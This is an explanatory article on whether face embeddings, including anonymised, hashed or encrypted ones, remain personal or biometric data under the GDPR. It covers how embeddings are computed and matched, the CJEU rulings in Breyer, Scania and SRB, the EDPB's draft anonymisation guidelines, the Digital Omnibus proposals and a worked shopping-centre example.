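# Whether anonymised or encrypted face embeddings still count as biometric data under data-protection law

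## What a face embedding is and what the law asks about it

A face embedding is a list of numbers, often 128 to 512 of them, that software computes from an image of a face. Engineers train the software to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. When an operator stores a list to compare with later faces, it serves as a face template. Operators of face-recognition systems often conclude that because they store only numbers, which look nothing like a face, they are not storing biometric data.

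It matters whether the conclusion holds, because the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, forbids using biometric data to identify people unless a listed exception applies. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

Vendors describe the technical difference between a face template and a photograph in several ways. IDEMIA, a French biometrics company, calls its template "a mathematical representation" and says that its system discards the images and that recreating a picture from the template is "technically impossible". Idency's *How Facial Recognition Works and Why We Don't Store Your Face* compares the stored template to a password hash. FileSpin's *Face Recognition Data Handling*, which covers an add-on for searching images by face, describes embeddings as "not directly identifiable images". None of these statements amounts to a claim that templates are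 not biometric data in law. IDEMIA's own diagram labels the contents of its central database "Biometric Data". GBG, which checks selfies against identity documents, describes a mathematical template in much the same way in its *Biometrics Notice* but classes it as biometric data.

### From camera image to stored template

Software first detects a face in the picture and draws a box around it. It then aligns the cropped face by shifting, scaling or rotating it so that the features are in roughly standard positions. Finally, a neural network turns the crop into the embedding.

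Two historical models illustrate the design. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) crops each face tightly, resizes it to between 96 and 224 pixels a side, and computes a vector of 128 numbers, which can be stored in 128 bytes without losing accuracy. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five facial points to produce a standard crop of 112 by 112 pixels and computes a vector of 512 numbers. Both models scale the vector to length one, so every face becomes a point on the surface of a many-dimensional sphere and only the vector's direction carries information.

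The training explains what the numbers are for. FaceNet learned from triplets: a photo of someone (the anchor, a), another photo of the same person (p), and a photo of somebody else (n). Writing f for the embedding, Schroff and colleagues adjusted the network towards satisfying

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

so that the same-person pair sits closer together than the different-person pair, with some room to spare. They used between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. Deng and colleagues instead trained their network to sort photos by person, with a penalty on the angle that squeezes each person's photos into a tight bundle. They then threw the sorting layer away and kept only the part that produces embeddings. They also removed from the test anyone who appeared in the training photos, so the accuracy they measured is accuracy on strangers. A system of this kind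 can embed, and later recognise, a passer-by whose name nobody has ever entered.

Notices such as Idency's and GBG's describe measurements like the distance between the eyes. In a learned embedding, no single number has to correspond to such a measurement, because the network works from pixels and its training only constrains how whole lists of numbers compare. The ICO, the British data-protection regulator, comes closer in *Biometric recognition*, where it defines a biometric feature as a digital summary of how someone's characteristics make them unique. It adds that such features are often "a string of numbers" and do not look like what they describe. Biometric features are therefore normally numerical and unrecognisable to the eye, so these properties do not show that the operator has done anything special to protect them.

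Templates are useful because they can be compared. IWGDPT's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a paper by a working group of data-protection authorities and independent experts, describes how a system converts a new picture, the probe image, into a template and compares it with the template of another photo. The comparison gives a score, and the system applies a threshold to that score to decide between "same person" and "different person".

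Many operators then delete the image, but the system can still recognise the person without it, as Idency itself tells customers. Vendors' assurances mostly concern template inversion, meaning the reconstruction of a recognisable face from a template. Even if inversion were impossible, the template might still be enough to pick the person out of a crowd.

### How two lists become a match

A toy version with three numbers per face is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a camera produces these embeddings, each of length one:

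- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- C = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The usual score for comparing two embeddings is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For vectors of length one, it is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

A and B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

A and C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

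With a threshold of 0.7, the system classifies A and B as the same person and A and C as different people. The calculation uses no names or images.

The threshold is a choice and is meaningful only for a particular model. FaceNet uses squared distance, which for embeddings of unit length equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The two pairs here therefore have squared distances of 0.08 and 1.04. Schroff and colleagues illustrate their model with a few photo pairs that a threshold of 1.1 would sort correctly. That threshold would also accept A and C in the toy example as a match.

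Testers describe the consequences of a threshold T with two rates:

- The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts at T.
- The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rightly accepts at T.

The American standards institute NIST, which tests commercial algorithms, reports the false match rate together with the false non-match rate, which is one minus the true match rate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) gives both as functions of the threshold T, since neither means much without it. Raising T can lower the false match rate and the true match rate but never raise either, so an operator who quotes only one of them has told you very little.

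Claims about face recognition accuracy have become much stronger since FaceNet, whose best network accepted 89.4% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports its misses on border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million.

Such figures come from verification, which checks one face against one claimed template. Identification searches for a face among many, so false matches accumulate across comparisons. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (August 2026) described a NIST identification test with a gallery of 12 million identities. If each comparison in a search of that size had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a person who was not in the gallery would match about twelve entries on average. Operators who search large galleries therefore need stricter thresholds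 or a further check.

Embeddings can also be used without a gallery of known people. Schroff and colleagues ran a standard grouping method over a user's personal photo collection, and it grouped pictures of the same person despite changes in lighting, pose and even age. Cross-camera face matching uses the same comparison to recognise that the person at the exit is the person who came in, perhaps without establishing who that is. These uses involve linkability, which is the possibility of telling that two records come from the same person, and singling out, which means distinguishing one person from others in a given context, with or without a name.

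### What "anonymised" can mean in practice

Operators use "anonymised" and "encrypted" for quite different operations.

Deleting the name attached to a face template doesn't change the numbers in it. If someone keeps a separate, protected list that can reattach the names, deleting them is pseudonymisation under Article 4(5) of the GDPR, and the data is still personal.

Hashing runs data through a one-way function that produces a short code. The same input always gives the same code, but a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. That suits passwords, which people type the same way every time. Two photos of a face almost never give the same embedding, so an ordinary hash would make matching unworkable, and Idency's analogy is weaker than it sounds. A face-recognition vendor's claim that its data is "hashed" is worth checking against what the software does.

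Encryption scrambles the template with a key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. FileSpin encrypts facial data "at rest and in transit", meaning on the disk and on the network. The phrase does not cover comparison, when a conventional system has to work on the unscrambled numbers.

Transforming a template means passing it through a secret or random function. The function is chosen so that its outputs, called protected templates, can still be compared with one another but are hard to reverse.

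Aggregation replaces records about individuals with totals, such as 412 visitors between noon and one o'clock. Recital 162 of the GDPR treats the result of statistical processing as aggregate data rather than personal data, on the understanding that nobody uses it for decisions about a particular person. The GDPR still applies to the processing that produces the total, including any embeddings the system computes.

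Article 6(4)(e) of the GDPR names encryption and pseudonymisation as examples of safeguards that count in a controller's favour when it wants to reuse personal data for a new purpose. Under that provision, the data remains personal even with these safeguards in place.

### Personal, biometric, special-category

The GDPR distinguishes three questions that people conflate when they claim that numbers are not biometric data. Its articles contain the binding rules, and the numbered recitals before them explain how to interpret those rules.

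Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Identification may be indirect, for instance through factors specific to someone's physical identity. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the controller or another person, given the cost, time and available technology. If the person is not identifiable, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

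Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51 photographs count only when they are processed through "a specific technical means allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person. The definition does not require the data to be a picture, and an embedding is a product of technical processing. An operator therefore cannot rule out an embedding just because it consists of numbers, but may still argue that those particular numbers cannot identify anyone.

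The GDPR forbids processing special-category data by default, and Article 9(1) includes in that category "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The purpose of the processing therefore matters when deciding whether a face embedding is special-category data, whereas the definition of biometric data in Article 4(14) concerns whether the data allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The exceptions in Article 9(2) include explicit consent and substantial public interest with a basis in law.

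A staff photograph on a company's intranet, above a name, is plainly personal data, but under Recital 51 it is not biometric data merely because it shows a face. If the company runs the photograph through an embedding network and the result is good enough to tell this employee from everyone else, the company holds biometric data. If it then searches the faces on its lobby camera for a match, to learn who has come in, it is processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely and needs an exception under Article 9(2). The data is personal at every stage, but that alone does not determine whether it is biometric or whether it is being used to identify someone uniquely. Data that is not personal, however, cannot be biometric data under the GDPR, which is why so many operators would rather argue about anonymity than about biometrics.

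This wording dates from 2016 and still applied in early December 2026, but changes are under discussion. The European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package (Osborne Clarke, *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus*, 2025). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The position is for talks with the European Parliament and does not itself change the law.

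The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft treats information as anonymous if it does not relate to an individual, or if the individual is neither identified nor identifiable.

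Someone has to answer these questions for a given system, and the GDPR divides the parties into controllers and processors. The controller determines the purposes and means of the processing, alone or jointly with others. The processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A shopping centre that decides to measure repeat visits by face is a controller, and a software firm that computes the embeddings only on the centre's instructions is a processor. If the firm begins using the same embeddings for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

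## Deciding whether an embedding is personal data

The same table of face embeddings can be personal data for the company that made it and anonymous data for someone who receives a copy. A claim that embeddings "are anonymous" is therefore incomplete until the operator says for whom. The test has three steps:

1. Choose whose ability to identify people counts. Usually this is the organisation holding the data, but there are exceptions.
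2. Ask whether the information relates to a person.
3. Ask whether an organisation in the chosen position could distinguish that person from others, by means reasonably likely to be used.

If the answer at step 2 or step 3 is no, the data is anonymous from that position.

Step 2 rarely helps an operator argue that an embedding is not personal data. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). An embedding describes one person's face, so its content makes the link whatever the operator plans to do with it. The main dispute is about perspective and means, and three of the Court's judgments are the main authorities on it.

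### From IP addresses to bank shareholders

*Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016) concerned the dynamic IP addresses of people who had visited German federal websites. The website operator could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court treated the addresses as personal data because the operator had legal means of getting the missing information. An organisation that keeps embeddings while another company keeps the names is in a similar position if it can lawfully obtain those names.

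*Scania* (C-319/22, 2023) concerned vehicle identification numbers, which manufacturers must make available to independent repairers and parts dealers. These numbers identify vehicles rather than people, but the Court held that such data can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who are reasonably likely to be able to identify someone. It is then personal data for those recipients and, indirectly, for the holder. So a firm that cannot recognise anyone from its embeddings may still be handling personal data if it supplies them to a company with a gallery of faces.

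The third case began in June 2017, when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution. The SRB asked the audit firm Deloitte whether shareholders and creditors would have fared better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. It later invited the shareholders and creditors to comment before it decided on compensation. They registered with proof of their identity and of what they had owned, and those who qualified received a personal link to an online form with seven questions.

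The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants, and each comment had a randomly generated 33-digit code. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments about the valuation to Deloitte with their codes but without the registration data, so only the SRB could connect a code to a name.

Five people complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. The General Court annulled that decision in April 2023, and on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU set the annulment aside. The case fell under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

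The Court first held that the comments related to their authors, because an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. The EDPS therefore did not also have to examine the comments' purpose or effect.

On identifiability, the Court rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data is personal for everyone as long as the identifying information exists somewhere. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had that information. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could not lift the protective measures while it controlled the processing and that the measures in fact stopped it from attributing comments to their authors, including by cross-checking with other data. The Court did not decide whether these conditions were met.

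The Court did not need to decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone, because the dispute was about the duty to tell people who will receive their data. That duty arises when the controller collects the data, so the Court assessed identifiability at that moment and from the SRB's perspective. The SRB therefore had to inform people about Deloitte either way. The Court rejected the SRB's argument that the data was not personal and sent its remaining argument, about good administration, back to the General Court. Although the SRB lost on identifiability, the judgment supports companies that now cite *SRB* to show that pseudonymised data can be anonymous for a recipient.

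The SRB staff who handled the comments had no access to the registration data or the key, yet the Court treated the SRB as one body that held both. A face-recognition operator with embeddings in one department and a customer database in another should expect the same treatment. In *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) calls this the traditional approach, but she thinks draft guidelines on the EU's Digital Markets Act may be a sign that internal separation will count for more.

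The SRB's codes were also random, so nobody could work out a code from knowing its author. An embedding is computed from the face, so anyone with the same model and a photograph of the person can produce an embedding close to the stored one without a key. The Court has not ruled on embeddings, but its condition about cross-checking is harder to meet with them than with random codes.

### What counts as identifying someone

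The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) incorporated *SRB* into its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The July 2026 text is version 1.0, and the consultation on it has closed. A final version might change the content and paragraph numbers, so anyone relying on the draft should first check whether the EDPB has adopted one.

In paragraph 19, the EDPB defines identifying a person as distinguishing them from others within a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name can do this, but so can other attributes. The EDPB gives the example of live camera footage of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so that combination identifies them within that street. An embedding describes a person far more exactly than a suit and a dog do, and it can still distinguish them the following week in different clothes.

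Another of the EDPB's examples closely resembles cross-camera matching. Several websites send an advertising company the pages a user has visited and a pseudonym derived from the technical fingerprint of the user's device, but no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The company uses the pseudonym to recognise the same user on different sites and decide which adverts to show. The EDPB considers those users identified or identifiable for the advertising company, even though it never deals with them directly. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that uses face embeddings to recognise the same person on different cameras.

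Face matching is approximate, but the EDPB does not require perfect accuracy. Under paragraph 87, a technique is effective if its result is close enough, and the confidence in it high enough, to distinguish people and treat them differently. A system that makes occasional false matches can easily meet that test. To argue that its system fails the test, an operator would have to show that the matching was too unreliable to act on, which would be hard to reconcile with its decision to pay for the system.

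### Whose position counts, and what they could do

Whether data is personal is normally judged from the position of the organisation holding it. Paragraph 15 of the draft makes an exception when a company handles data on a controller's behalf, in which case the controller's position counts for both. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. The EDPB derives this rule from the purpose of the provisions on processors, which is to stop controllers from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing. *SRB* contains no such holding, and a court could take a different view.

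The EDPB contrasts the agency with an independent research institute that receives extracts from patient records and decides for itself how to use them. In the institute's case, its own ability to identify patients counts.

Paragraph 21 deals with onward transfer and builds on *Scania* and *SRB*. It applies if the holder is reasonably likely to be able to transfer the data and it "cannot be ruled out" that the recipient has such means of identifying people. The data is then personal for the transfer and the recipient's later processing, and indirectly for the holder. This standard is demanding for anyone who wants to publish embeddings or sell them widely.

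According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality. This is the case when the law prohibits the identification or when it is impossible in practice, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The EDPB adds that an organisation's means include those it can obtain from others. If a company can't run a technique itself but can easily hire a firm that will, the technique counts as one of its means.

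The EDPB cautions in paragraph 31 against relying on operators' common claim that they have no interest in identifying anyone. Motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and identification can happen by accident or under compulsion. The value of the identified data to the holder still matters, to the extent that it offsets the cost of identifying people.

A contract that forbids identification does not settle whether an embedding is personal data either. Under paragraph 34, such a contract is not equivalent to a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures. The EDPB gives legal prohibitions more weight because it assumes that people generally obey the law, but evidence of weak enforcement or previous breaches can rebut that assumption.

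The argument that data is anonymous because identifying someone would cost too much is also getting weaker. The EDPB considers most documented re-identification techniques feasible on ordinary hardware, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and expense further. Cost still matters when the additional information is scattered or hard to obtain. Comparing two embeddings takes only a few hundred multiplications, so any obstacle would be obtaining the right model and a photograph. Under paragraph 35, anonymous data becomes personal again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant.

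### The three criteria

For cases that are not obvious, the EDPB proposes a technical assessment with three criteria, which update those in a regulators' opinion of 2014.

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attribute values relating to a single individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in a different dataset. This is the wording of William Fry's *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*, a law firm's summary, turned into the active voice.
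- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data.

An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, depends on the data under assessment, and could not come from general knowledge or information about the wider population. For example, if a shopping centre publishes a figure showing that most lunchtime visitors leave within an hour, you could guess that your colleague will do the same. That guess relies on information about visitors in general, not on your colleague's data, so the inference is not meaningful and the criterion is met.

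Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. Data that fails a criterion is not automatically personal, but calls for further analysis of whether the failure makes someone identifiable. In particular, the EDPB wants controllers to test whether isolated records, possibly together with linked data, allow anyone to single out individuals. According to *Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, the harder question for a unique record is whether its uniqueness enables the relevant organisation to distinguish that individual and treat them differently.

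A controller can apply the criteria in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences in what organisations can access, so it errs on the side of treating data as personal. The contextual approach assesses each organisation separately and reflects the legal standard more fully. A controller may start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one, but a complainant cannot use the simplified approach to prove that a company's data is personal.

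### A table of embeddings in three pairs of hands

Suppose a shopping centre stores a row whenever a camera detects a face. It deletes the images immediately and never collects names. Four of the rows look like this:

| Row | Camera | Time | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, main entrance | 12:01:07 | e₁ (512 numbers) |
| 2 | 3, main entrance | 12:01:09 | e₂ (512 numbers) |
| 3 | 7, pharmacy | 12:19:40 | e₃ (512 numbers) |
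| 4 | 9, car park | 12:44:15 | e₄ (512 numbers) |

The embeddings in rows 1, 3 and 4 have cosine similarities of about 0.8 with one another. Row 2 scores below 0.2 against each of them. With a threshold of 0.7, the software treats rows 1, 3 and 4 as one visitor who came in at 12:01, was at the pharmacy at 12:19 and reached the car park at 12:44.

The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, and mentions a set of photos, several of which show the same face. By that definition, rows 1, 3 and 4 form one record once someone has run the comparison.

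For the operator, the No Record Isolation criterion is not met, because no other visitor has this combination of embedding, places and times. Uniqueness alone proves little, since almost any two lists of 512 decimals differ. It matters more that the visitor's next embedding will resemble the earlier ones.

The No Linkage criterion also fails if the centre has other records to compare. Camera numbers and times may match parking tickets or card payments, and the embedding would match a photograph from a loyalty account. If the visitor is identifiable, the visit to the pharmacy is also a meaningful inference, because it reveals something about that person that general footfall figures could not.

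The centre has the cameras and software to recognise this visitor on the next visit, and a guard or an advertising screen could respond to that visitor in particular without the centre knowing their name. The table is personal data for the centre even if the centre only ever counts repeat visits, because the definition depends on whether the centre could treat people differently.

The table is also personal data for the software vendor that hosts it, even though the vendor has no access to the centre's cameras and would not know any of the visitors. The vendor processes the data on the centre's behalf, so under paragraph 15 the centre's position counts. If the vendor starts using the embeddings to improve its own product, its own position becomes relevant for that use. Even then, a face-recognition firm that holds the model and a collection of faces is unlikely to have a much stronger case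 that the embeddings are not personal data.

Suppose the centre gives a copy of the embeddings to an independent university researcher who studies crowd movement. She chooses her own methods, has no connection to the centre's cameras and holds no photographs of faces. Whether the embeddings are personal data for her depends on her own ability to identify people from them.

The embeddings still fail No Record Isolation because they are as unique as before. She can also group the rows into visits. But knowing that somebody went from the entrance to the pharmacy does not yet let her treat that person differently. To link a row to a person, she would need a photograph of someone who might have been there, and either the model that produced the embeddings or another way to make her own embeddings comparable with them.

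She has no faces to compare today, but the test covers what she could reasonably obtain. If the centre used a publicly available model and its website shows photographs of its staff, she could compute embeddings from those photographs and look for the employees in the table. No Linkage then fails, and the linked rows are personal data for her. Since the EDPB treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately, a few recognisable employees could bring the whole table within the GDPR.

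If the model is proprietary, neither she nor anyone she could hire has access to it, and she works in a secure environment that she can't copy data out of, the likelihood of identification might be insignificant and the table anonymous for her. This also depends on how hard it is to reconstruct faces from embeddings without the original model, which needs testing. She would also have to consider leaks. In a similar EDPB example about medical data, a research institute considers accidental recipients, hackers and public authorities.

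If she wants to publish the table with her paper, it also matters whether the people who might download it could identify anyone from it. The Court took this approach to a press release in *OC v Commission* (2024), where the likely readers included investigative journalists with better research skills than the average person.

Even if the table is anonymous for the researcher, the centre's copy is still personal data. Under *SRB*, the centre would also have needed to tell visitors about recipients when it collected their data, just as the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte.

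The centre would do much better to group the rows into visits itself, replace each embedding with a random visit number and round the times before giving the researcher the data. She could still study how people move around the building, but she could no longer match a new photograph to a row. Someone who knew that a particular person had been there might still recognise an unusual route. Even so, the researcher would be much closer to Deloitte's position, which a recipient of embeddings can't simply assume it shares.

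### How far the relative reading goes

The EDPS, supported by the EDPB, had argued before the Court of Justice of the EU that a relative test would let controllers remove data from the law's scope by sending it to an outside company. The Court answered that if later recipients may be able to identify people, the data is personal for that transfer and for those recipients' processing of it. This rule is reasonable in principle, but in practice it depends on someone noticing the later transfer, and people whose embeddings have moved between companies cannot easily do so.

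Defenders of the relative reading reply that a stricter rule has drawbacks too. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata argues that if anonymisation for a particular recipient becomes too unattractive, controllers will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque compliance arrangements. That seems right for the researcher above, who has no use for faces and would be better off with random numbers. But the argument is weak for an operator whose system must recognise people to work.

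Stakeholders also disagree about singling out. The EDPB gathered views from 115 participants at an event in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). The EDPB (2026) reported that some participants wanted it to reconsider the singling-out criterion for online identifiers. Others insisted that such identifiers are personal data because companies use them to take action on individuals, for example with targeted advertising. The EDPB's draft of July 2026 is closer to the second view, as the device-fingerprint example shows.

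The event was also meant to inform the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation*. The EDPB released the draft guidelines for consultation in January 2025, eight months before *SRB*, and had not finalised them when the report on the event came out in February 2026. A vendor that relies on the draft therefore needs to read it alongside the judgment.

Courts have so far been unwilling to let companies use the relative test as a general exemption from data-protection law. Stalla-Bourdillon discusses two decisions from February 2026.

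In the British case, which arose under the Data Protection Act 1998, attackers collected data from more than 5.6 million payment cards used at DSG Retail's shops. For most cards they got only the number and expiry date. DSG argued that this was not personal data in the attackers' hands, so its duty to secure personal data did not cover the theft. The Upper Tribunal agreed, but the Court of Appeal, which discussed *SRB* favourably, held that a controller must protect data that is personal in its own hands, whatever the thief can do with it. By the same reasoning, a camera operator would not be able to justify neglecting the security of its embeddings by arguing that a hacker would not recognise the faces.

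The French case concerned coded health data. The company GERS held records of 13.4 million medical consultations linked to 4 million patient codes, and about 78 million customer identifiers from pharmacies. The data included ages, sexes, prescriptions and dates, but no patient names. The French data-protection authority found that it could reconstruct individuals' care with ordinary spreadsheet software and the companies' own lists of codes. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, agreed that the data was personal, even though nobody had worked out a patient's identity. The court relied on *OC v Commission*, not *SRB*, though Stalla-Bourdillon considers the result consistent with both.

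Neither case involved faces, but they suggest that the argument over *SRB* matters less for camera operators than for those who receive data from them. A company that can match the next face to its stored embeddings can distinguish people by its own means, and on that point the relative and stricter readings lead to the same result.

### The attempt to change the definition

In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the relative test into Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The accompanying recital, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), added that if the organisation passed the information to someone who could identify the person, the information would become personal data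 only for that recipient.

This departs from *Scania* and *SRB*, where the Court held that the data also becomes personal, indirectly, for the organisation that supplies it. The difference could be large for embeddings, because a company with no gallery could supply them to one that has a gallery and argue that the GDPR applied only to its customer. The Commission also proposed to set technical criteria, together with the EDPB, in an implementing act, a more detailed measure that it adopts under an existing law.

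The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026 according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that they argued the Commission should not decide by implementing act "what is no longer personal data after pseudonymisation", since this determines where data-protection law applies. White quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

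The member states were not persuaded either. The compromise text of 20 February 2026 dropped the Commission's definition and the implementing act, and instead tasked the EDPB with issuing guidelines on when a person is identifiable and when pseudonymised data may cease to be personal for certain organisations. Several delegations had thought the new definition would be a "substantial change" to the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*.

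The digital-rights group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the deletion. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) opposed it, favouring a relative test in the binding text. It criticised the compromise for moving what was left of the reform into recitals and guidance while enlarging the EDPB's mandate. The criticism has some merit, because the EDPB's guidelines will become even more important in practice if the Council's approach prevails. Controllers will remain responsible for their own assessments, however, and courts will still have final authority over what the GDPR means.

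The Council's October 2026 position keeps the existing definition of personal data. Talks on that position can start only when the European Parliament has its own, which it did not have as of 25 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Commission's wording could still return during those talks. Until an amendment takes effect, whether an operator's embeddings are personal data depends on the existing Article 4(1), as the Court interprets it.

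## Deciding whether it is biometric data and whether the stricter rules apply

An embedding can be personal data without falling under the GDPR's rules on biometrics. Article 4(14) determines whether it is biometric data, and Article 9(1) determines whether the operator needs a special exception to use it. An unnamed face embedding usually meets the definition in Article 4(14). Most of the argument is about Article 9(1), particularly whether an operator "uniquely identifies" people when it recognises them without knowing who they are.

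### An unnamed embedding under Article 4(14)

To meet the definition of biometric data, the data must be personal, result from specific technical processing, relate to a bodily or behavioural characteristic, and allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Row 3 of the shopping centre's table, which holds a camera number, a time and 512 numbers but no name, is a good test case.

The row is personal data for the centre but may be anonymous for the university researcher. The first element of the definition in Article 4(14) is that the data must be personal data, so the same row can be biometric data for the centre but not for her.

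The second element, "specific technical processing", distinguishes the embedding from the picture. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (final version January 2020) require the processing to measure the characteristic, so ordinary video footage is not biometric data. Els Kindt's *A First Attempt at Regulating Biometric Data in the European Union* traces the phrase to the Council, which added it in 2014. The Commission's original proposal had covered any data about bodily characteristics that allowed unique identification, and the international standard for biometric vocabulary still includes the raw image.

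For the third element, the article only requires the data to relate to a physical characteristic. An embedding computed from a face meets this requirement even if, as an operator might object, the numbers in a learned embedding don't measure particular features. An embedding computed only from clothes would not meet it, because clothing is not a characteristic of the body.

The fourth element is that the data must "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. Kindt links "allow" to identification and "confirm" to verification. The same model and a named photograph are enough to put a name to row 3, so the row would meet this element even if "unique identification" meant establishing a civil identity, such as a legal name.

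"Unique" identification can't mean error-free identification, because no biometric system would qualify. But if the faces are so small or blurred that embeddings of different people match as closely as embeddings of the same person, the data does not allow unique identification. An operator that relies on this argument should be able to show both the false match rate and the true match rate on its own footage.

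### Data that could identify someone but is not used to

Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when its processing has the purpose of uniquely identifying someone. According to Kindt, the European Parliament asked for the general prohibition, and negotiators added the words about purpose in 2016, in the last round of talks. They left the prohibition narrower than the definition:

| What the operator does | Biometric data? | Special-category data on that ground? |
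|---|---|---|
| Records video and runs no face software on it | No | No |
| Computes embeddings to study how image quality affects them, without trying to recognise anyone | Yes, if they could identify someone | No |
| Keeps embeddings to recognise people | Yes | Yes |

Footage may still be special-category data for another reason. The EDPB gives the example of images of identifiable people at a political event or on strike, from which someone could deduce their opinions.

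Kindt objects that the definition does not cover the risks of collecting raw images. Companies and governments can build large databases of faces under the ordinary rules, and police may later search them without telling the people concerned. She contrasts this with *Gaughran v The United Kingdom* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights, taking facial recognition into account, found that keeping a man's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph interfered with his private life. Kindt would extend the definition to data that is "fit for use by automated means" for identification or verification. That would cover raw images, but it would also make almost every clear portrait on the internet biometric data.

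She also argues that use, rather than the ability to identify someone, decides when data becomes biometric. The word "allow" in Article 4(14) suggests otherwise. The EDPB gives her some support by describing footage as biometric only after technical processing intended to contribute to identification. On her reading, the embeddings in the middle row of the table would not be biometric data. But they fall outside Article 9(1) on either reading, so an operator rarely needs to resolve this point.

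Embeddings are more likely than photographs to fall under the stricter rules in Article 9, because an operator usually computes embeddings to compare them. The operator can't wait for the first match before applying Article 9. The EDPB says that if a controller wants to detect someone coming back, the operation falls under Article 9 "from the start".

An operator that claims another purpose should be able to explain why that purpose requires embeddings. An operator counting customers over sixty needs an age estimate for each face but has no obvious reason to keep the 512-number embeddings afterwards. Even if the explanation is convincing, the data is still personal, and Article 9 will apply if the operator later starts matching faces.

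### Whether recognising an unnamed person is enough

The EDPB's video guidelines give the example of a shop owner who wants to choose adverts according to customers' age and gender. The system detects those characteristics and sorts people into groups, but does not generate templates to identify anyone uniquely. The EDPB considers this outside Article 9, provided that the shop processes no other special-category data.

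The other shop stores templates so that billboards in different places can keep showing a visitor tailored adverts. The EDPB considers this biometric identification because the system uses physical characteristics to detect and track specific individuals when they come back into view. On this reading, recognising a returning visitor counts as biometric identification even if the shop does not know the visitor's name.

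The stricter rules also apply to the data of people the operator is not trying to identify. In another of the EDPB's examples, a hotel uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have given explicit consent, but the system has to examine the other guests to find them, so it is unlawful unless those guests have consented too. According to a similar example about a shop, quickly deleting the templates of people who have not consented does not remove the need for their consent. An operator's assurance that it deletes non-matching faces within a second is therefore relevant to risk, but Article 9 still applies.

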